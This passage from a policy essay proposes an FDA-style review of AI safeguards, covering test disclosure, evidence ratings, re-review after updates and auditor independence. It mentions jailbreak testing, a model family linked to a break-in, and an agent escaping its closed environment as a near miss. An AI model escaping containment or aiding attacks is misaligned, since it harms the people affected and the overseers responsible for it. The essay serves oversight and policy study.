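A full report of successful attacks would help attackers, so any requirement needs rules about disclosure. One option is to file the evidence confidentially with a regulator. Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), takes this approach to government access to models. It provides for nondisclosure rules and protection against hackers and dishonest insiders. A regulator's archive would need similar protection, since it could hold the most effective known attacks on every major model.

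Secrecy makes it harder to catch a regulator's mistakes. Görgen points out that the FDA publishes its evaluations and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas intelligence agencies usually keep their work secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the head of the National Security Agency both help set the threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it, without any outside check.

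Drug regulation has had this problem too. In the 1970s, the World Health Organization collected reports of drug side effects from many countries. The FDA held the only US copy and could not release other countries' data, so Wardell and Lasagna couldn't get side-effect data on drugs available in Britain but not in the United States. That data would have helped them judge whether the FDA was right to keep those drugs out.

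A compromise would be to publish the results and keep the attacks confidential. The public could see how many testers took part, how long they worked, how often they succeeded with and without the safeguard, and how many harmless requests the safeguard blocked. Attackers could use even these figures to find the model that is easiest to break. But customers and regulators gain much more than an attacker does from reading that a model's safeguards cost $24 to defeat. The attacker gains little because finding out by trying would cost about the same.

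### Small developers and open models

Testing costs about the same for small companies as for large ones. A $3 million testing programme would take 0.03% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 30% at one that earns $10 million. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that startups, universities and open-source developers could not survive the delays. The AI Now Institute, which is much more favourable to regulation, also calls the FDA a clear example of regulatory hurdles holding back competition.

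Legislators can exempt small companies, as California does. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* defends thresholds based on cost or computing power, while accepting that these can be poor guides to risk. But a small company's model may be just as dangerous as a large one's, and training a capable model gets cheaper over time. Drug law requires even small companies to prove that their drugs work.

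Small companies could often rely on a larger developer's tests as evidence, because many of them build products on that developer's model and never train their own. They would need their own tests only for changes that could weaken the model's safeguards.

Open-weight models are a more serious problem because users can remove the safeguards, so a developer may have no way to prove that they will keep working. For a model with dangerous abilities, requiring that proof before the developer can rely on the safeguards could amount to a ban on releasing the weights. The developer could still release a model that lacks those abilities if tests showed that other people could not easily add them. But if an equally capable open model is already available from another country, blocking a new one would have all the drawbacks of a ban and prevent little harm.

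### Which objections apply to which requirement?

The table rates how strongly each objection counts against each kind of requirement.

| Objection | Reporting | Proof before reliance | Proof before use | Model approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It delays useful models | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Strong |
| It fits AI badly | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Developers drop useful safeguards | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
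| Developers optimise for the test | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| It burdens small developers | Moderate | Strong without exemptions | Strong without exemptions | Strong without exemptions |
| It could block open models | Weak | Strong for dangerous models | Weak | Strong for dangerous models |

Objections to a reporting requirement are the weakest, mainly because developers have to do the least to meet it. A developer could report that its filter fails half the time and release the model the next day. That may be acceptable for a filter against offensive text, because customers can read the report and choose another product, but it is not acceptable for a safeguard against pandemics. The case for requiring proof that a safeguard works before relying on it is strongest there, despite the delay.

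## How could a requirement reach AI systems already in use, and who would judge the evidence?

If a law required developers to prove that a safeguard works before relying on it, many of the safeguards it covered would already be in use. Congress created the same problem for drugs in 1962, when it required proof that they were effective. The FDA eventually dealt with it through the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI), in which expert panels rated the claims for drugs already on sale.

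A similar review could work for AI. The hypothetical version below adapts DESI's steps to AI safeguards. It is not any government's plan, although researchers have proposed some of its parts.

### From claims to consequences

The review would start by listing developers' claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies' claims about their mitigations are often vague, which is partly why outsiders have verified so few of them. Each developer would therefore have to file a specific claim for every safeguard it had relied on in deciding to release a model. The claim would name the product, the harm, the likely attackers and the size of the safeguard's effect.

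US regulators could start without a new law. The AI Now Institute points out that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, can already ask companies for evidence behind their public claims. But a company could avoid such a request by saying nothing about its safeguards.

The regulator would then group the claims by type of mitigation and type of harm, so that the same experts judged similar claims. The EU's Code of Practice already contains a usable list of mitigation types. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), these include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse, and opening a model to vetted users first. If ten developers each sold models in three ways and used these four measures against four kinds of harm, there would be at most 480 claims, compared with the about 16,000 that DESI's panels judged.

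The grouping should be used to assign reviewers, but each claim should be rated separately. The FDA could apply a study of one neomycin cream to others because it thought their other active ingredients were interchangeable. But two companies' filters can work very differently even if both block questions about viruses.

The regulator also has to set a deadline, because a company with a product on the market gains from delay. Congress gave drug companies two years, which is longer than most AI models stay current. Six months would leave time for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran, provided the regulator published its standard of evidence before the six months began. Claims about the worst harms would come first. To remove the incentive to delay, the panel would rate any claim without evidence "unproven" after the deadline.

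DESI had six ratings, and companies didn't know what to do about the one called "effective, but". Four ratings with fixed consequences would be clearer.

| Rating | What the panel found | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Adequate tests back the claim | The developer may rely on the safeguard |
| Partly supported | Adequate tests back only a weaker claim | The developer must file the weaker claim and make up any shortfall in protection |
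| Unproven | No adequate test either way | The developer may keep the safeguard on but can't rely on it, and has 30 days to limit access if the release depended on it |
| Contradicted | Adequate tests show that the safeguard fails | The same, but the developer must limit access at once and tell its customers |

Panels will often see a clean test result alongside a reported failure. Kaur calculates that at a harm rate of 1%, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. If harmful answers are rare enough, the single failure counts for more. For rare and catastrophic harms, a panel should therefore usually give more weight to a failure it can reproduce than to a few hundred passed tests.

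### Rating a filter against biological weapons

Suppose a developer says its filter "prevents help with biological weapons". The panel can't test that until it knows whom the filter is supposed to stop and how completely. So the developer files a narrower claim that, with the filter on, beginners who use its model will do at most five percentage points better on a harmless laboratory task than beginners with only the internet. Following Clymer and colleagues, the developer defines a beginner as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

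The developer submits results from a fixed test in which the filter blocked 99% of 2,000 harmful prompts, and a report that outside experts found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 hours. It also submits a randomised study with 200 beginners in each group.

| What the group could use | Share who completed the task |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 8% |
| Internet and the model with its filter | 11% |
| Internet and the model without its filter | 24% |

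The unfiltered model raised the success rate by 16 points, and the filter appears to have removed 13 of them. The filter's effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 20 points.

But the developer's claim is about the three points of help that remain. The interval for that figure runs from about three points below zero to almost nine above, so the panel can't confirm that the remaining help is within the five-point limit. It rates the claim "partly supported" because there is good evidence that the filter greatly reduces the model's help, but not that it reduces it enough.

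The developer must now change its claim to match. It also has to make up the shortfall, because its decision to release the model depended on the five-point limit. A larger study would need about 1,650 people per group to bring the top of the interval down to five points, even if the estimate stayed at three, and no laboratory trial so far has come close to that size. It would be more realistic to improve the filter, which stays on throughout, or to limit virology questions to vetted users.

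Even the top rating would not account for beginners who switch to another model. The panel should therefore record which comparable models were available when it decided.

### What voids a rating?

A drug's formula can stay the same for decades, so a DESI rating could last, but AI developers keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds. They acknowledge that experts haven't agreed on how big a change should trigger a new review.

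A regulator that voided the rating after every change would discourage repairs. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Under such a rule, it would lose its rating every day, so it might leave known vulnerabilities unfixed. But updates can also make a filter worse. If each daily update had a 1% chance of seriously weakening the filter, the chance of at least one such failure in 90 days would be about 60%.

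The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can agree a plan for future changes with the agency in advance. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), FDA guidance on these plans calls for test data that the manufacturer keeps separate, and a 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests that modified devices could go through benchmark tests again. A plan for the biology filter might look like this:

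| Change | What the developer must repeat |
|---|---|
| The filter learns from recent jailbreaks | An automated test on hidden prompts, before the update goes live |
| The filter becomes less strict, or the model starts accepting images | The automated test and an expert attack |
| A new model runs behind the same filter | Both of these, plus tests of what the new model can do |
| The new model helps beginners much more than the old one | All of these, plus the randomised study |

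Small repairs would then take hours, and the developer would need a new randomised study only when the danger had grown. The developer could deploy an urgent repair before the test finished, with a provisional rating until then.

The plan works only if the test prompts stay secret. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view or train on auditors' test material without permission. They also suggest planting recognisable data in the tests, so that auditors can check later whether a model was trained on them.

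### Remedies that don't add to the risk

Removing a weak filter would leave the model on sale with less protection, so the remedy has to limit either the developer's claims about the filter or people's access to the model. For example, the developer could lose the right to cite the filter as a reason for release, or have to switch off the dangerous capability for everyone except vetted users.

Limiting access hurts people who depend on the model for legitimate work, so the hypothetical scheme allows 30 days when a safeguard is merely unproven. That would give a hospital laboratory time to apply for vetted access or switch to another product. But 30 days is too long if tests have shown that a safeguard against pandemics fails.

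These remedies do little about a model whose weights are already public. In 1937, the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to track down the drug Elixir Sulfanilamide. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models before release, recounts that they recovered all 234 gallons that remained. Inspectors could not do the same with model weights that thousands of people have copied. A poor rating could still warn businesses against using the model, and a regulator could require companies that run it for customers to add their own filters. For new models, the review would have to come before the developer released the weights. The EU's Code already lists initially withholding the weights as a possible mitigation.

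Many companies build products on another firm's model. A rating could cover their products, just as the FDA's decision about an original drug in DESI could cover its copies. The AI Now Institute points to another useful precedent, the drug master file, which an ingredient supplier uses to give the FDA confidential information. Companies that buy the ingredient can then refer to the file in their own applications. An AI developer could similarly file its evidence once, and a company that built a tutoring app on the developer's model could cite the rating.

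However, a copied drug is nearly identical to the original, while an AI product may differ from the model it's built on. The tutoring company should be able to cite the rating only if it leaves the safeguards on and doesn't train the model further. If it gives the model new tools, it should have to test that change. If the panel later downgrades the original safeguard, every product that cites the rating should lose it on the same day.

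### Who should judge?

The FDA both writes the rules for drug trials and decides whether companies have met them. The Federation of American Scientists objects to giving the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) both roles under Trump's executive order, because no outsider with technical expertise could catch the agency's mistakes.

This objection is weaker against the FDA, which works more openly and, in DESI, let outside panels make the first judgement. An agency can both set and apply a standard if others can check its work.

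There are at least four candidates to judge the evidence about AI safeguards.

| Judge | Who usually pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Can handle national secrets | Political pressure |
| Licensed private auditor | The developer under review | Can expand quickly | Depends on its clients |
| Federally funded research centre | A government agency | Secure facilities and no money from developers | Depends on its sponsor |
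| Expert panel | The regulator | Wide expertise at low cost | Can't run large tests itself |

Recent events at the US government's AI testing centre show how political pressure could arise. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former government officials who said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its test reports, and Congress began asking why in August.

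Critics worry that the White House could have the centre's findings changed or toned down to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither story describes anyone changing a finding, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

The centre's budget is also small, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a review of a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, but in such a review auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. An audit that relies mainly on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more, so the centre could afford about ten a year if it did nothing else. The more expensive audit is worth it because it can detect whether a company has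 picked out its most favourable results, which the DESI panels had trouble doing when companies chose the key references.

Private auditors could help judge the evidence. Large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's governor signed laws in September that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California must start certifying the organisations by January 2028.

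The main problem with private auditors is that the company under review usually chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company whose auditor missed a huge fraud, as a warning about auditors that depend on a few large clients. In other industries, a common rule of thumb is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Because there are so few leading AI developers, a specialist auditor would struggle to stay below that limit.

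Even a respected non-profit can depend on the company it investigates. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 of model access in its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI supplied the access free, and the model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR could not easily have done the work without OpenAI's help, though this doesn't show that its findings were wrong.

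A levy on developers would stop an auditor's income from depending on its findings. If the leading developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.02% would raise $20 million, twice CAISSI's budget. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues mention both ideas but say there is little evidence about which would work best. They also recommend a body that licenses auditors and can revoke their licences, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably benefit from a rule that required them.

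An independent audit doesn't help if the auditor is asked to check the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. An AI safety audit could fail in the same way if the auditor checked only that a filter was running.

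The Federation of American Scientists prefers federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These are independent organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on AI developers for money. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation adds that such a centre can recruit from the same pool of people as industry, which is hard for an ordinary government office.

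Under the Federation's plan, the Defense Department would choose the centres, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the centres would be checking the work of one of their sponsor's own agencies. A sponsor outside the defence agencies would make the check more credible. The centres the Federation names have AI experience mainly in security, so they would need to bring in biologists to judge the filter in the example.

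Expert panels would be the option most like DESI, which used 180 specialists. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026 to advise on its AI rules. Finding enough people without conflicts of interest is difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and people often change jobs. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

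A panel could let experts who own shares in the company under review explain the evidence but not vote. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for audits, in which the lead auditor may not own shares in the audited company and everyone else must disclose theirs.

Since each judge has a serious weakness, it is probably best to divide the work. The regulator would publish the standard, and research centres or licensed auditors would run the tests. A panel would then rate the claims and publish its reasons. The regulator would impose the consequences, and developers could appeal to a court. This would be slower than letting one agency do everything, but several groups would have a chance to catch a mistake or a biased decision.

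Most evaluators now get the same access as ordinary users, but whoever runs these tests needs much more. To measure a filter's effect, testers need access to the model without the filter, and they need to send it many requests. To test account bans, they need ordinary accounts that the company doesn't recognise as test accounts, and legal protection for breaking its terms of use. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. In the hypothetical review, the panel would then rate the claim "unproven".

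### Evidence after release

The AI Now Institute observes that the FDA has less power after a drug goes on sale, because the company already has permission to sell it. The agency still collects evidence from doctors and companies, who report side effects, and from researchers, who search electronic health records for unreported harms.

For AI, a regulator would need figures on use as well as incident reports. Suppose one company reports 12 serious incidents in 6 billion conversations, and another reports four in 500 million. Their rates are two and eight per billion, so the company with fewer incidents has the worse record. Even the rates can mislead, because a company with better monitoring will find more of its own incidents.

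Users may not report the harm either. A patient who reacts badly to a drug has a reason to tell a doctor, but someone who uses a model to commit fraud won't report it, and the victim may not know AI was involved. A regulator would therefore have to collect reports from banks, police and companies that suffer cyberattacks. It should also ask for reports of near misses, such as an agent that escapes its closed environment without doing damage, because in other industries near misses often precede serious accidents.

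A regulator would learn little from incident data about safeguards against pandemics, so it would have to rely on repeated tests. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, testers keep attacking the system after release and monitor social media and black markets for new attack methods. The developer also buys jailbreaks from black markets if the price falls below what a beginner might pay. A falling price would also suggest that the safeguards had become easier to beat.

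The regulator also needs the power to act on a bad result. *Certified Safe* proposes that each approved model come with a document listing the conditions for offering it and the safety measures the developer must maintain. A developer that broke a condition would lose its permission, so the regulator would not have to build a new case from scratch.

How quickly the regulator must act depends on the attack. Suppose testers need two weeks to confirm that a safeguard has collapsed, the panel needs two weeks to change its rating, and the regulator takes four weeks to hear the developer's side. The regulator would then restrict access after eight weeks, which would be soon enough in Clymer and colleagues' simulation, where the risk takes three months to pass the limit. For an attack that takes only days, the regulator would have to restrict access before the hearing and restore it quickly if the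 developer was right.
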